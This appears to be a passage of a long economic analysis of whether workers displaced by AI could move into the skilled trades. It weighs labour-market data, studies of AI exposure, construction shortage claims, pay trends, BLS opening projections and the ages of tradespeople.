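The October figures can't be compared with those from a year earlier because a government shutdown prevented the October 2025 survey, but the March figures can. Between March 2025 and March 2026, unemployment rose from 6.1% to 7.6% in construction and extraction but only from 3.7% to 3.8% in office support, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-13. Employed and unemployed people by occupation, not seasonally adjusted* (2026).

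These figures miss some people who have lost knowledge work or can't find it. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked and can't get hired as an analyst doesn't count as an unemployed analyst. A displaced lawyer who takes a job in a shop doesn't count as unemployed.

Payroll records are better for finding people whom firms never hired. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" uses data from ADP, a payroll company that handles pay for one in six American workers (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, ranks occupations by AI exposure, splits them into five groups, and compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups with workers of the same age in the other three.

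Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of these young workers fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. Nearly half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it is not the share of jobs that disappeared.

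Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread displacement across the economy. Firms seem to have adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people. The declines were largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. The gap remained when the researchers excluded technology firms or accounted for interest rates and remote work. But it shrank when they accounted for education, and part of it began before generative AI was widely used. The researchers call their results descriptive and don't claim to know how much of the gap AI caused.

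The household survey suggests that about 12 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs. If two-fifths of them work in the more exposed occupations, an 11% fall is roughly half a million jobs, or 1% of the knowledge workforce. This may be too high, because the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, measured displacement is probably still below the table's top row, though it is growing.

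Other studies of young workers disagree about AI's role. Tucker, at the US Census Bureau, found that employment among 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries fell by 12.4%, but attributed up to a quarter of the fall to monetary policy. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, note that young people in exposed occupations suffered similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. In Denmark, the decline was no worse in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Johnston and Makridis found that employment rose in more exposed US sectors, but their data stop in 2024.

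### What the null results can rule out

Most studies that compare workers of all ages find no clear relative fall in employment in occupations exposed to AI. This null result may mean that there was no such fall, or that the estimates are too imprecise to detect one.

Meng and Chen calculated how large a fall in employment could have gone undetected. From late 2024 to mid-2026, American workers reported using generative AI for between 4.1% and 6.3% of their working hours, and said this saved them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their hours. At the dates used in one of the comparisons, each hour with AI saved about 0.36 of an hour. In the extreme case where employers turn all the saved time into job cuts, an occupation that did a tenth of its work with AI would lose about 3.6% of its jobs.

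They repeated a comparison by the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale, using the government's household survey. The data were compatible with losses of up to 0.39 for each hour of AI use. The extreme case is 0.36, so the null result can't rule out even that. A second comparison couldn't rule out its extreme case either, because the limit was 0.45 and the extreme case was 0.35. In a third, across 686 occupations, the margin of error would have to shrink by at least half before the data could rule out the extreme case.

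This doesn't mean the extreme case happened. The calculation assumes that AI use rises in proportion to an exposure score and that every occupation responds alike. Meng and Chen also made some of their choices after seeing results, and the first comparison was so close that slightly better data could reverse the answer. If employers had cut jobs equivalent to 2.2% of the hours worked by about 164 million Americans, around 3.6 million jobs would have been lost. Unemployment was near 4%, so that could have happened only if most of the people who lost those jobs had found others or stopped looking.

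When a programmer becomes an electrician, employment falls in an exposed occupation and rises in a less exposed one, and both changes widen the measured gap. Successful moves into the trades could therefore make displacement look worse in these comparisons.

In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that the company doesn't see a significant impact of AI on the American labour market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts this with Dario Amodei's warnings of huge white-collar job losses. McCrory found that unemployment had not worsened among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates, compared with people in less exposed jobs. He pointed out that there is no occupation in which Claude can handle every task, and that complex work still needs someone to direct the AI and catch its mistakes.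 He wrote, "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now," or at least not because of AI.

Both men work for Anthropic, so the company's commercial interests can't explain why they differ. They differ partly because McCrory's forecast covers one year and Amodei's range extends to five. McCrory also relies on unemployment by occupation, which misses graduates who never got a first job. His evidence is good reason to doubt that AI has already put many experienced office workers out of work, but weaker reason to doubt that it will do so in the future.

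### How many people may have to move

*Workforce in motion*, a study by the consultancy McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, estimates that about 11 million Americans, or 7% of employees, may need a new occupation by 2035 (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026). The estimate ranges from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast firms automate and how much this reduces their need for staff. In the main scenario, automation removes work equivalent to about 36 million jobs, and economic growth creates demand for more than 40 million. Far fewer than 36 million people have to change occupation, because much of the change happens within occupations.

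If a tenth of the 11 million looked for trade work, they would equal 8.8% of current trade employment. Spread over ten years, that is about 0.9% a year, with a full range of 0.5% to 1.3%. These figures aren't fully comparable with the table above, because many of the 11 million are not knowledge workers. Ramírez and colleagues expect more than 70% of the declining employment to be in the lower two-fifths of the pay scale, mainly in office support, retail and sales, and transport and logistics.

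The typical newcomer to the trades may be a payroll clerk or a shop assistant, and far fewer will be lawyers on six-figure salaries. A clerk who completes the training could earn more as an electrician. Former drivers and shop workers would compete with former office workers for apprenticeships, so counting only knowledge workers understates the number of newcomers.

McKinsey's estimate comes from a model, and McKinsey has some interest in predicting disruption because it sells advice on reorganising workforces. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects much less disruption. In its *Employment Projections* (2026), office support loses 752,100 jobs between 2025 and 2035, a fall of 4.0%, while computer and mathematical occupations grow by 7.3%. If a quarter of the people who would have held those lost jobs turned to the trades, they would add 1.5% to trade employment over the decade.

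Part of the difference arises because the official figure is the net change in a broad group, so growth in one office occupation can offset losses in another, even if the people involved have to change jobs. The rest comes mostly from assumptions about technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace, and argues that past technologies changed occupations gradually because employers needed time to work out how to use them. It also warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster. Given how quickly AI improved in 2026, the bureau's projection is better treated as a low estimate than as a central one.

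### Whether displaced workers would spread out

The economist John Horton argues in his blog post *AI, Labor, and the Parable of the Horse* that even millions of displaced workers might not be a problem for the trades if they moved into many different occupations. The job counts he uses are from about a decade ago.

He was answering a gloomy comparison between people and horses, which lost nearly all their work to the internal combustion engine. He argued that horses fared so badly because they could only push and pull. Most people in low-paid jobs use a mixture of physical, mental and social skills, so when one job disappears they qualify for many others.

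Horton's example was a delivery driver, who at the time earned about $16 an hour. He listed 23 other large occupations with roughly similar pay, including nursing assistants, office clerks, construction labourers and general repair workers. Those occupations had 31.4 million workers in total, compared with about 827,000 delivery drivers. If half the drivers lost their jobs and spread across the other occupations in proportion to their size, each occupation would grow by only 1.3%. If the displaced drivers all became general repair workers, that occupation would grow by 31%.

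The argument works best when one occupation shrinks and similar ones don't. Seven of the 23 occupations on the list are clerical jobs, such as bookkeeping and customer service, that AI now threatens as well. They employ 11.6 million workers. Without those seven, the drivers would still add only 2.1% to each remaining occupation, but the former clerks would be looking for the same jobs at the same time.

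Horton made an exception for specialists. Among the large occupations he listed near accounting, nursing and market research paid about as well, while software development and law paid more. An accountant could enter very few of the listed jobs without substantial retraining, so accountants are the horses in his comparison. He thought their savings and general education would cushion them. He also thought accounting was far from being automated, which is no longer a safe assumption. Software development has since become one of the most exposed occupations. Accountants now have fewer alternatives at similar or better pay than when Horton wrote, which could make a trade more attractive.

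His argument also gives a way to choose between the columns of the scenario table. American employers have about 103 million employees outside the knowledge occupations, 12% of them in the trades. If displaced knowledge workers spread across these occupations in proportion to their size, about 12% would seek trade work, close to the table's "a tenth" column. Displacing 5% of knowledge workers would then add about 2.5% to the trades and to every other occupation outside knowledge work.

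Care work could take many of the others. Official projections in Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) show employers adding 847,300 jobs for home health and personal care aides between 2025 and 2035, more than office support will lose. Schools and hospitals also employ millions of people. But aides earn less than the average American worker, and nursing and teaching usually require a degree and a licence. People who can't live on an aide's wage or afford several more years at university may consider the trades instead, which would push the share above 12%. However, women are more exposed to AI on average, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, and few women have so far gone into the trades, which would push the share down.

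Newcomers would also have to spread out across the trades, but the advice they hear points them towards a few well-known ones. If AI displaced 5% of knowledge workers and a tenth of them became electricians, plumbers or heating and cooling mechanics, those three trades would have to take in 261,000 people, equal to 16% of their current workforce. If AI displaced 10% and the same share entered those trades, there would be 32 newcomers for every 100 current workers, about the same ratio as in the hypothetical town.

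## What reports of a shortage of tradespeople measure

In the hypothetical town, 30 newcomers lowered plumbers' pay by a quarter when the trade was in balance, but left it unchanged when contractors were already 30 people short. Trade associations, consultancies and newspapers publish many figures on staff shortages in the real trades, but most of these figures measure something other than a shortage at the going wage.

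### The 349,000 workers that construction must attract

The best-known figure comes from Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), a trade association of American construction firms. In *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026* (2026), ABC estimated that the industry would have to attract 349,000 workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027. Its proprietary model adds about 3,450 jobs for each extra $1 billion of forecast construction spending, a ratio based on past spending and payrolls. The model also takes into account current vacancies, unemployment in the industry and expected retirements. ABC doesn't break down the total, except to say that retirements account for most of the 2026 figure.

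A number like this can be large even if no employer is short of staff. Suppose a contractor has 100 electricians, four of them retire during the year, and new work requires one more. The contractor's recruitment need is five. If each job takes a month to fill and no two are open at once, the contractor has one vacancy for five months of the year and none for the other seven.

ABC's chief economist, Anirban Basu, similarly described the 349,000 as the number needed "just to keep the supply and demand for labor in equilibrium". He also thinks that some trades and regions are already short of workers, and that the gaps will widen and labour costs will rise if too few people join. Others often treat the whole figure as a shortage. NCCER, which writes training courses for the industry, calls it "the shortage for the coming year" in *Construction Needs 349K New Workers in 2026* (2026).

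ABC's phrase "net new workers" is also confusing, because it sounds like growth in the number of jobs. More than half of the 349,000 would replace people who retire, so recruiting all of them would have raised employment by less than 175,000. Construction employment grew by 124,000 in the year to October 2026, according to Contractor's *Construction Employment Dips by 3,000 in October* (2026). Comparing that growth with the full 349,000 therefore makes the shortfall look much larger than it was.

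The estimate is also very sensitive to forecasts of construction spending. In January 2025, ABC expected the industry to need 499,000 workers in 2026 because it assumed lower interest rates would raise spending (Floor Daily, *Construction Industry Needs 439,000 New Workers in 2025*, 2025). A year later, forecasters expected very little growth in spending, and ABC cut its estimate by 150,000. The ratio of jobs to spending hardly changed, going from about 3,550 per $1 billion (Contractor Supply, *Construction Industry Must Gain 439,000 Workers in 2025*, 2025) to 3,450. At the newer ratio, a cut of 150,000 corresponds to about $43 billion of spending, roughly 2% of annual US construction spending. The estimate of 456,000 for 2027 is based on spending growing again, so it could change just as much.

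### The 2.1 million unfilled jobs

*America's 'silent army' of skilled tradespeople are retiring* (Lake, 2026), an article in Fortune, gives a much larger number: 2.1 million skilled trades jobs could go unfilled by 2030, at a cost of up to $1 trillion a year. Lake credits the property company JLL, which had cited the US Department of Education.

The estimate that Fortune reported for the skilled trades almost certainly began as a forecast for manufacturing. In May 2021, Deloitte's *US Manufacturing Skills Gap Could Leave As Many As 2.1 Million Jobs* (2021) announced a study by the consultancy and the Manufacturing Institute with the same number of jobs, year and $1 trillion figure. The full study, Deloitte's *Creating pathways for tomorrow’s workforce today* (2021), covers only manufacturing. It includes assembly jobs that need no technical knowledge and leaves out the electricians and plumbers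 who work on buildings.

Deloitte expected manufacturers to have 4 million jobs to fill between 2020 and 2030, of which 2.5 million would come from retirements and 1.5 million would be new. It judged that employers would probably fill 1.9 million of them and counted the other 2.1 million as unfilled. The 2.1 million is a total over ten years, whereas factories had about 500,000 vacancies at any one time when Deloitte did the study. Deloitte also surveyed manufacturers between December 2020 and February 2021, during the pandemic, when hiring was unusually difficult.

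The growth part of the forecast now looks too high. Manufacturing had 12.3 million jobs at the end of 2020 and about 12.9 million in 2023, and R&D World cites an official projection of only 110,000 more by 2030. That would be growth of about 700,000 jobs over the decade. With Deloitte's other numbers unchanged, 1.3 million jobs would go unfilled. Deloitte has since published a lower estimate, that 1.9 million manufacturing jobs could go unfilled between 2024 and 2033.

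Another 2.1 million figure in circulation does concern the trades, but it doesn't count unfilled jobs. The labour-market data company Lightcast estimated that 135 skilled trades have about 2.1 million openings a year, roughly three for every person who finishes a relevant training programme, as Facilities Dive reported. Lightcast also gives a "talent gap" of 1.3 million workers. Subtracting the people who finish training from the openings leaves about 1.4 million, so the gap appears to be mostly a count of openings without a newly trained person to match. Employers fill many of these openings with people who learned on the job or who move from another firm. JLL's comparison of nearly 600,000 trade jobs advertised in a year with 150,000 new apprentices has the same weakness.

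### What contractors report

Contractors consistently report that hiring is hard. The Associated General Contractors of America (AGC), another trade association, and NCCER surveyed firms in July and August 2026 and received 1,830 responses. According to AGC's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* (2026), 87% of firms had openings for hourly craft workers. Of those firms, 50% found the jobs harder to fill than a year earlier and another 38% found them just as hard. A quarter of contractors had at least 11 unfilled craft jobs. In AGC's 2025 survey, *Construction Workforce Shortages Are Leading Cause Of Project Delays* (2025), 92% of firms reported struggling to find workers.

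Firms reported similar difficulty hiring across the trades. Among those with openings for electricians, 81% had difficulty filling them, compared with 79% for mechanics, 77% for HVAC technicians, 76% for concrete workers and about three-quarters for plumbers. Desk jobs were almost as hard to fill. Among firms looking for estimators, who work out what a job will cost, 72% had difficulty, as did 74% of those looking for project managers and supervisors. If difficulty filling jobs meant a shortage, construction would be almost as short of office staff as of plumbers.

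These shares are high partly because AGC asks contractors whether they have difficulty hiring without specifying the pay. A contractor who offers $30 an hour in a town where plumbers earn $40 will truthfully report that plumbers are hard to find. AGC also uses the results to lobby for training money and easier immigration, and its members know this when they answer. But 55% of contractors had raised craft workers' base pay by more than they had the year before, and 42% had projects delayed because they or their subcontractors lacked workers.

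The same survey contains signs of weak demand. Over the previous year, 37% of firms had cut their headcount by at least 5%, while 34% had increased it by at least 5%. More than half had seen a customer cancel, postpone or shrink a project other than a data centre in the previous six months. But among firms with annual revenue above $500 million, 79% had grown.

Contractors mostly lack trained people. Half said the available candidates didn't have the necessary skills, certificates or licences, and 42% said that new hires failed to turn up or soon quit. An accountant without training would also be unqualified, so even a real shortage today does little to help someone who would need years to qualify.

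### Vacancies and unemployed construction workers

Official vacancy data are harder to exaggerate because they count jobs that employers are actively trying to fill. American construction had 259,000 vacancies, or 3% of its jobs, on the last day of October 2026, according to *Construction's labor market turnover sped up in October* (Phillips, 2026). That was 32% more than a year earlier but 16.5% fewer than in September. The count includes office jobs in construction firms and leaves out repair jobs in other industries, such as factory maintenance.

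The number of construction vacancies is small compared with some of the inflows of workers that AI could cause. If AI displaced 5% of knowledge workers and a quarter of those displaced sought trade work, there would be 652,000 newcomers, or two and a half per vacancy. If a tenth did, there would be 261,000, or about one per vacancy.

Many vacancies would exist even without a shortage, because people change jobs. *Nearly 200K construction workers quit in September* (Phillips, 2026) reports the highest number of quits in more than three years. If each of those jobs stayed empty for a month, quits alone would keep nearly 200,000 vacancies open. But people tend to quit when they can get a better offer, so frequent quitting is also a sign that employers are competing for staff.

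Economists often compare vacancies with the number of unemployed people who could fill them. In October, 3.6% of construction workers were unemployed, against 4.1% of workers in all industries. With 8.4 million people on construction payrolls, a 3.6% rate implies roughly 310,000 unemployed construction workers, somewhat more than the number of vacancies. Some of them live too far from the vacancies or lack the right skills, but the two numbers are close enough to suggest that the construction labor market is near balance.

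Construction unemployment varies with the season because builders lay people off in winter. Design and Build With Metal (2026) reported that it jumped to 5.0% in December 2025, above the overall rate. By August 2026 it was 3.1%, the lowest for any month in 26 years of data, according to AGC's *Contractors Add 22,000 Jobs In August* (2026). Either figure alone could mislead, so it is safer to compare the same month in different years. Contractor's *Construction Unemployment Rate Falls 0.3% Year Over Year* (2026) puts the fall between September 2025 and September 2026 at 0.3 percentage points, so the market had tightened only slightly.

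In Britain, the usual figure comes from the Construction Industry Training Board (CITB), which collects a levy from employers to pay for training. It estimates that construction will need an average of 41,200 extra workers a year between 2026 and 2030, or 1.6% of its 2025 workforce. The estimate covers growth, replacing people who leave and keeping the workforce stable as others come and go, so it is also a recruitment need. ABC's figure, 4.2% of American construction jobs, is more than two and a half times as high, but the two bodies use different methods, so American construction isn't necessarily that much shorter of workers.

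CITB's average can be right over five years and still be a poor guide for someone looking for work now. An index of British construction activity, on which any reading below 50 means contraction, fell to 43.0 in November 2026. Business Quarter's *UK construction downturn deepens as housebuilding contracts* (2026) describes this as the steepest decline in five months. It also reports falls in employment and demand for subcontractors, so a newly trained bricklayer would find few firms hiring.

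### The pay test

If employers can't find enough workers, they should bid against one another, and pay in the trade should rise faster than pay elsewhere. In 1957, the economists David Blank and George Stigler applied this test to American engineers, whose employers had long complained of a shortage. They found that engineers' pay had fallen relative to other workers' since 1929, which made a lasting shortage hard to believe.

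Lightcast found that skilled trades pay 31% more than other jobs that don't require a degree, as Supply & Demand Chain Executive reported. But a steady premium can simply compensate people for years of training and for dangerous or uncomfortable work, so a growing premium is better evidence of a shortage.

AGC's figures show the pay premium for construction over almost three years. They give average hourly pay for workers below supervisor level, including most craft workers on site and many office staff.

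| Month | Construction | All private employers | Construction premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $34.95 | $29.48 | 18.6% |
| December 2024 | $36.43 | $30.67 | 18.8% |
| December 2025 | $38.08 | $31.76 | 19.9% |
| August 2026 | $39.36 | $32.53 | 21.0% |

Construction passes the test, at least since 2025. The premium hardly moved in 2024, then grew by more than two percentage points in 20 months. But ABC's estimate of how many workers the industry needed to recruit fell from 501,000 in 2024 to 349,000 in 2026, when the premium was growing fastest. ABC's estimate, the best-known measure of the shortage, is therefore a poor guide to how hard employers are bidding for workers.

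About half of construction's gain in pay growth relative to the private sector came from slower growth elsewhere. Construction's annual pay growth rose from 4.2% in 2024 to 5.0% in August 2026, while growth across the private sector slowed from 4.0% to 3.3%. Hiring has also stalled in the wider economy. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). If AI holds down office pay, the trades will look increasingly short of workers on this test even if contractors are no keener to hire.

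A fall in the supply of workers may also explain part of the rise. Texas Contractor reported that construction pay growth rose from 3.9% in October 2025 to 4.5% in November and December, although the industry was losing jobs. ABC attributed this to immigration policy, which had shrunk the workforce. If the people who left were mostly lower-paid labourers, average pay would also rise without anyone getting a raise. A shortage caused by immigration policy could end quickly if the policy changed.

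Pay growth was steadier in a broader measure that includes supervisors. It stayed between 4.2% and 4.4% in every month from May to September 2026, according to *Average Hourly Earnings of All Employees, Construction* (2026) from FRED, the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data service. Prices were rising by about 3.5% a year in June, so construction workers were getting a small real raise. In a severe shortage, pay would probably be rising much faster.

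Housing looks quite different. The National Association of Home Builders' *Wage Growth for Residential Building Workers Continues to Cool* (2026) reports that pay for residential building workers rose only 1.0% in the year to June 2026, to $39.74 an hour. After inflation, it fell 2.4%. Two years earlier, their pay had been rising by as much as 9.4% a year. Residential builders and their subcontractors employed 0.6% fewer people in August than a year before, while the rest of construction employed 2.8% more.

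The association's pay figure covers firms that build or remodel homes, including their office staff. It excludes specialist contractors, who employ most electricians and plumbers, so it is weak evidence of what a plumber earns for work on a house. It is strong evidence, though, that builders weren't bidding for the carpenters and site crews they employ directly.

### Why a shortage might not show up in pay

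Kenneth Arrow and William Capron replied to this kind of test in "Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises" (1959). They argued that a shortage can last for years if demand keeps growing and employers are slow to raise pay. Employers take time to notice that they can't fill a job, decide that only better pay will fill it, and get the raise approved, by which time demand has grown again.

The hypothetical town can illustrate this. Each $1 by which the wage is too low leaves it three plumbers short, because customers want 1.5 more and 1.5 fewer people are willing to work. Suppose customers want three more plumbers every year, so that the wage needed to balance the market rises by $1 a year. Suppose also that contractors raise pay by 10 cents a year for each plumber they lack. With *g* for the yearly growth in demand and *k* for the yearly raise per missing plumber, the shortage settles at:

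shortage = *g* / (3 × *k*) = 3 / (3 × 0.10) = 10 plumbers

At that point, contractors raise pay by $1 a year, so the wage keeps pace with demand but stays $3.33 below the level that would balance the market. Ten newcomers could find work without lowering anyone's pay. If demand stopped growing, the shortage would halve in a little over two years.

Arrow and Capron's argument explains how a shortage can continue while pay is rising, as is roughly the case in American construction as a whole. It doesn't explain a shortage in a trade where relative pay is falling, because employers who were slow to adjust would still be raising pay, but by too little to end the shortage. So the argument can't be used to defend the claim that home builders were short of workers in mid-2026.

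Training delays should push up skilled tradespeople's pay even more. Higher pay may persuade someone to start an apprenticeship, but until that person qualifies, contractors can only compete for people who already have the skills.

Pay can also fail to rise because a raise for one worker often becomes a raise for everyone. A contractor with 20 electricians on $40 an hour might need to offer $44 to attract another. If the others find out, they will want $44 too, and the new hire will then cost $44 plus 20 raises of $4, or $124 an hour. If an extra electrician would bring in $100 an hour, the contractor does better to leave the job open at $40 and keep telling surveys that electricians are hard to find. That vacancy is real, and a newcomer willing to work for $40 could fill it without pushing pay down. It is hard to tell how many vacancies are like this, but the large share of firms that increased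 their raises suggests that many contractors do pay more when they have to.

Some unmet demand never becomes a vacancy. A plumber who works alone and turns down three jobs a week doesn't advertise for staff, so the official figures don't count that work. The customers wait, do the work themselves or give up. The delays in AGC's survey are evidence of similar unmet demand on larger projects. But a plumber who turns work away may not want the trouble of employing anyone, in which case a newcomer would have to set up a competing business to get the work.

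National averages also hide large local differences. In September 2026, construction unemployment was 1.7% in Maryland and 9.5% in North Dakota. About half of American metropolitan areas had added construction jobs over the year, with Houston gaining the most and Atlanta losing the most, according to AGC's *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026). Oregon had lost 10,700 construction jobs, about 9% of the total, since construction employment there peaked, according to Megaw's *Oregon Construction Has Lost 10,700 Jobs Since Its Peak* (2026). An office worker in Portland who retrains would compete with experienced people who have just lost their jobs, while contractors in Houston might be turning down work for lack of workers.

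### How close each trade is to balance

Monthly pay data cover industries rather than occupations, so the pay test cannot be applied directly to plumbers or electricians alone. The table is a judgement about the United States in late 2026, based on the evidence above.

| Work | Main evidence | Likely state of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Electricians on data centres, factories and power projects | 81% of firms hiring electricians report difficulty; specialist contractors outside housing added 3.0% more jobs in a year | Short of qualified people |
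| Mechanics and HVAC technicians | 79% and 77% report difficulty; no separate monthly pay data | Probably somewhat short |
| Plumbers and pipefitters | About 75% report difficulty; work is split between housing and large projects | Short on large projects, near balance in housing |
| Concrete workers | 76% report difficulty; demand depends on nearby projects | Varies by place |
| Carpenters and crews employed by home builders | Real pay fell 2.4%; fewer residential jobs | No shortage, perhaps a surplus |
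| Welders and factory mechanics | An old ten-year forecast and individual employers' accounts | Unclear |

The case for a shortage is strongest for electricians. Basu also singled them out, because data centres need people who can do precise wiring. But the evidence is for a shortage of qualified electricians, and contractors who lack them may be unable to take on more apprentices.

Vacancies give a rough idea of how large the overall shortage could be. At most, all 259,000 construction vacancies are unmet demand, and the industry is 3% short of workers. If the roughly 196,000 vacancies in October 2025 were ordinary turnover, only the 63,000 added since then reflect a shortage, which is less than 1% of construction jobs. Both figures leave out work that contractors turn away, which would raise them by an unknown amount.

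If labor markets in the other trades are about as tight as in construction, those trades could absorb newcomers equal to 1% of their workforce, and perhaps 2% or 3%, before pay came under downward pressure, provided the newcomers had the right skills and lived in the right places. That would be enough if AI displaces 2% of knowledge workers and a tenth of those displaced turn to the trades, but not if it displaces 5% and a quarter of them do, which would add 5.2% to the trade workforce. In the second case, most of the newcomers would have to wait for jobs to open up as tradespeople retire or customers want more work done.

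## How many places retirements open

The hundreds of thousands of openings a year in official projections are real, but apprentices, career changers and immigrants already fill most or all of them. People who recommend the trades often cite these projections and point out that a large generation of tradespeople is about to retire.

### What counts as an opening

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects the average number of openings a year in each occupation over the next decade. BLS's *Occupational openings and separations* defines them as a sum:

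openings = growth in jobs + people leaving the labour force + people moving to other occupations

People who leave the labour force include parents who stop work to look after children and people who go back to college, as well as retirees. According to its *Occupational Separations Methodology Frequently Asked Questions*, BLS counts a departure only if the worker is out of the labour force for at least four months in a row or moves to an occupation in a different broad group. An electrician who becomes a construction manager therefore creates an opening, but one who becomes a plumber doesn't, because both trades belong to the construction and extraction group. An electrician who joins another contractor doesn't create an opening either, and most hiring is of this kind. American employers made 68.9 million hires in 2018, against 19.7 million openings.

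BLS projects about 587,000 openings a year in construction and extraction from 2025 to 2035. It expects employment in the group to grow by 5% over the decade. If about 7 million people, including the self-employed, work in it now, that growth adds roughly 35,000 jobs a year. The other 550,000 or so openings come from people leaving.

The split is similar in the three trades that people recommend most. The figures below come from BLS's *Electricians*; *Plumbers, Pipefitters, and Steamfitters*; and *Heating, Air Conditioning, and Refrigeration Mechanics and Installers*. The number of workers who leave each year is yearly openings minus yearly growth, and the last column shows that number divided by average employment over the decade.

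| Trade | Jobs in 2025 | Openings a year | From growth | From people leaving | Share who leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 821,000 | 72,700 | 7,600 | 65,100 | 7.6% |
| Plumbers and pipefitters | 510,600 | 42,000 | 3,450 | 38,550 | 7.3% |
| Heating and cooling mechanics | 440,900 | 40,600 | 4,800 | 35,800 | 7.7% |

Most of these leavers are probably not retiring. BLS's *Projected Occupational Openings* (2020) breaks down the leavers from installation, maintenance and repair, the group that includes heating and cooling mechanics. BLS expected 195,700 people a year to leave the labour force between 2018 and 2028 and 413,900 to move to other occupations, so only 32% would stop working. If the same share applies to electricians today, about 21,000 leave the labour force each year and 44,000 change occupation. The 21,000 includes the parents and students as well as retirees,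 so retirement would account for at most 29% of electricians' openings.

Fewer tradespeople could also move to other occupations just when office workers need their places. BLS projects these moves by using ten years of survey data to estimate how age, education and other characteristics affected people's chances of changing occupation, then applying the results to the people now in each trade. But some of those who left the trades became managers, estimators or sales staff, and AI may reduce the number of those jobs. If a quarter fewer electricians changed occupation, the trade would have 11,000 fewer openings a year, which is more than BLS expects growth to add.

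### Who already fills the openings

BLS describes openings as positions that are "created and filled" during a year, so the projection already assumes that someone takes each one. It measures only demand, because BLS doesn't project how many people will want to enter each occupation. BLS also assumes the whole labor market will be in balance in 2035. Its figure of 72,700 openings for electricians is therefore compatible with a shortage, a surplus or neither.

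The usual entrants are school-leavers starting apprenticeships, people from other jobs, immigrants, and former tradespeople returning to work. Many already work on site. BLS's *Construction Laborers and Helpers* counts 65,000 electricians' helpers and 45,300 plumbers' and pipefitters' helpers. Some of them later train in the trade they assist. A contractor has good reason to prefer a helper who has turned up on time for a year to an accountant with no site experience.

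Electricians have enough data for a rough estimate of how many places the usual entrants leave.

1. IEC (2026), an association of mostly non-union electrical contractors, publishes the number of non-union electricians and their share of the trade. Dividing one by the other gives about 690,000 employed electricians in 2022 and 750,000 in 2025, a gain of 20,000 a year.
2. At the leaving rate in the table, 7.6%, about 55,000 electricians left each year.
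3. To lose 55,000 people and still grow by 20,000, the trade must have taken in about 75,000 a year.
4. BLS projects 72,700 openings a year from now on. About 7% of electricians are self-employed, so roughly 68,000 of the openings are for employees.
5. If the usual intake continues, 75,000 people will compete for 68,000 places, and displaced office workers will find none spare.

The leaving rate comes from a statistical model and may be wrong, but an error would matter little because a higher rate would raise both the past intake and the future openings. The result depends mostly on how fast the trade grows. BLS expects it to add about 7,000 employees a year, a third of its recent pace. If work on data centres and power lines kept it growing by 20,000 a year, there would be about 81,000 openings for employees, and 6,000 of them would be left over.

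Those 6,000 places would be enough for some of the inflows AI could cause. Suppose AI displaces 5% of knowledge workers over ten years, a quarter of them seek trade work, and they spread across the trades in proportion to each trade's size. About 4,000 a year would then try to become electricians. But if a tenth of the displaced workers headed for the three best-known trades, about 12,000 a year would try to become electricians, twice the number of places left over in the better case.

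The usual intake isn't fixed. A displaced programmer of 30 who is good at mathematics may well beat a school-leaver to an apprenticeship, but the school-leaver then needs a job somewhere else, and the trade employs no more people than before. Some young people might also stop applying once they saw how many others were competing for places. That would leave more room for office workers, though it would happen because prospects in the trade had worsened.

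The unions and schools that recruit for the trades often describe a much more severe shortage. IBEW Local 3, a branch of the electricians' union, says that about 10,000 electricians retire or change careers each year while only 7,000 enter. If only 10,000 of 821,000 electricians left each year, the average career would last 82 years. The trade would also be shrinking by 3,000 people a year, but IEC's figures show that it has been growing. The numbers may describe a smaller group, such as union members in certain areas, but they can't be right for the whole country.

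### How old tradespeople are

Three widely repeated claims about age are that the median electrician is 55, that one electrician in five is over 55, and that 41% of the construction workforce will retire by 2031. The first two can't both be true, because a median of 55 would mean half of all electricians were at least that old.

The first claim is wrong. The government's household survey puts the median age of all American workers at about 42, and electricians are within a couple of years of that. Other trades are no older. Data USA's *Plumbers, pipefitters, and steamfitters*, which republishes Census Bureau data, gives an average age of 40.6 in 2024 for plumbers and pipefitters. Its *Heating, air conditioning, & refrigeration mechanics & installers* gives 39.8 for that trade. Yet Tidewater Tech, a trade school, tells prospective students that the average heating and cooling professional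 is in their mid-50s. It credits the figure to a contractors' association, whose members are mostly business owners, and owners tend to be older than their employees. If the figure mostly describes owners, that could explain the gap of about 15 years, but the figure would then be useless for predicting how many technicians will retire.

The second claim is plausible but unremarkable. About 23% of American workers are 55 or older, so if one in five electricians is in that age group, electricians are slightly younger than the workforce as a whole. Accountants and office managers are also retiring, but people don't usually treat that as evidence of a coming shortage in those occupations.

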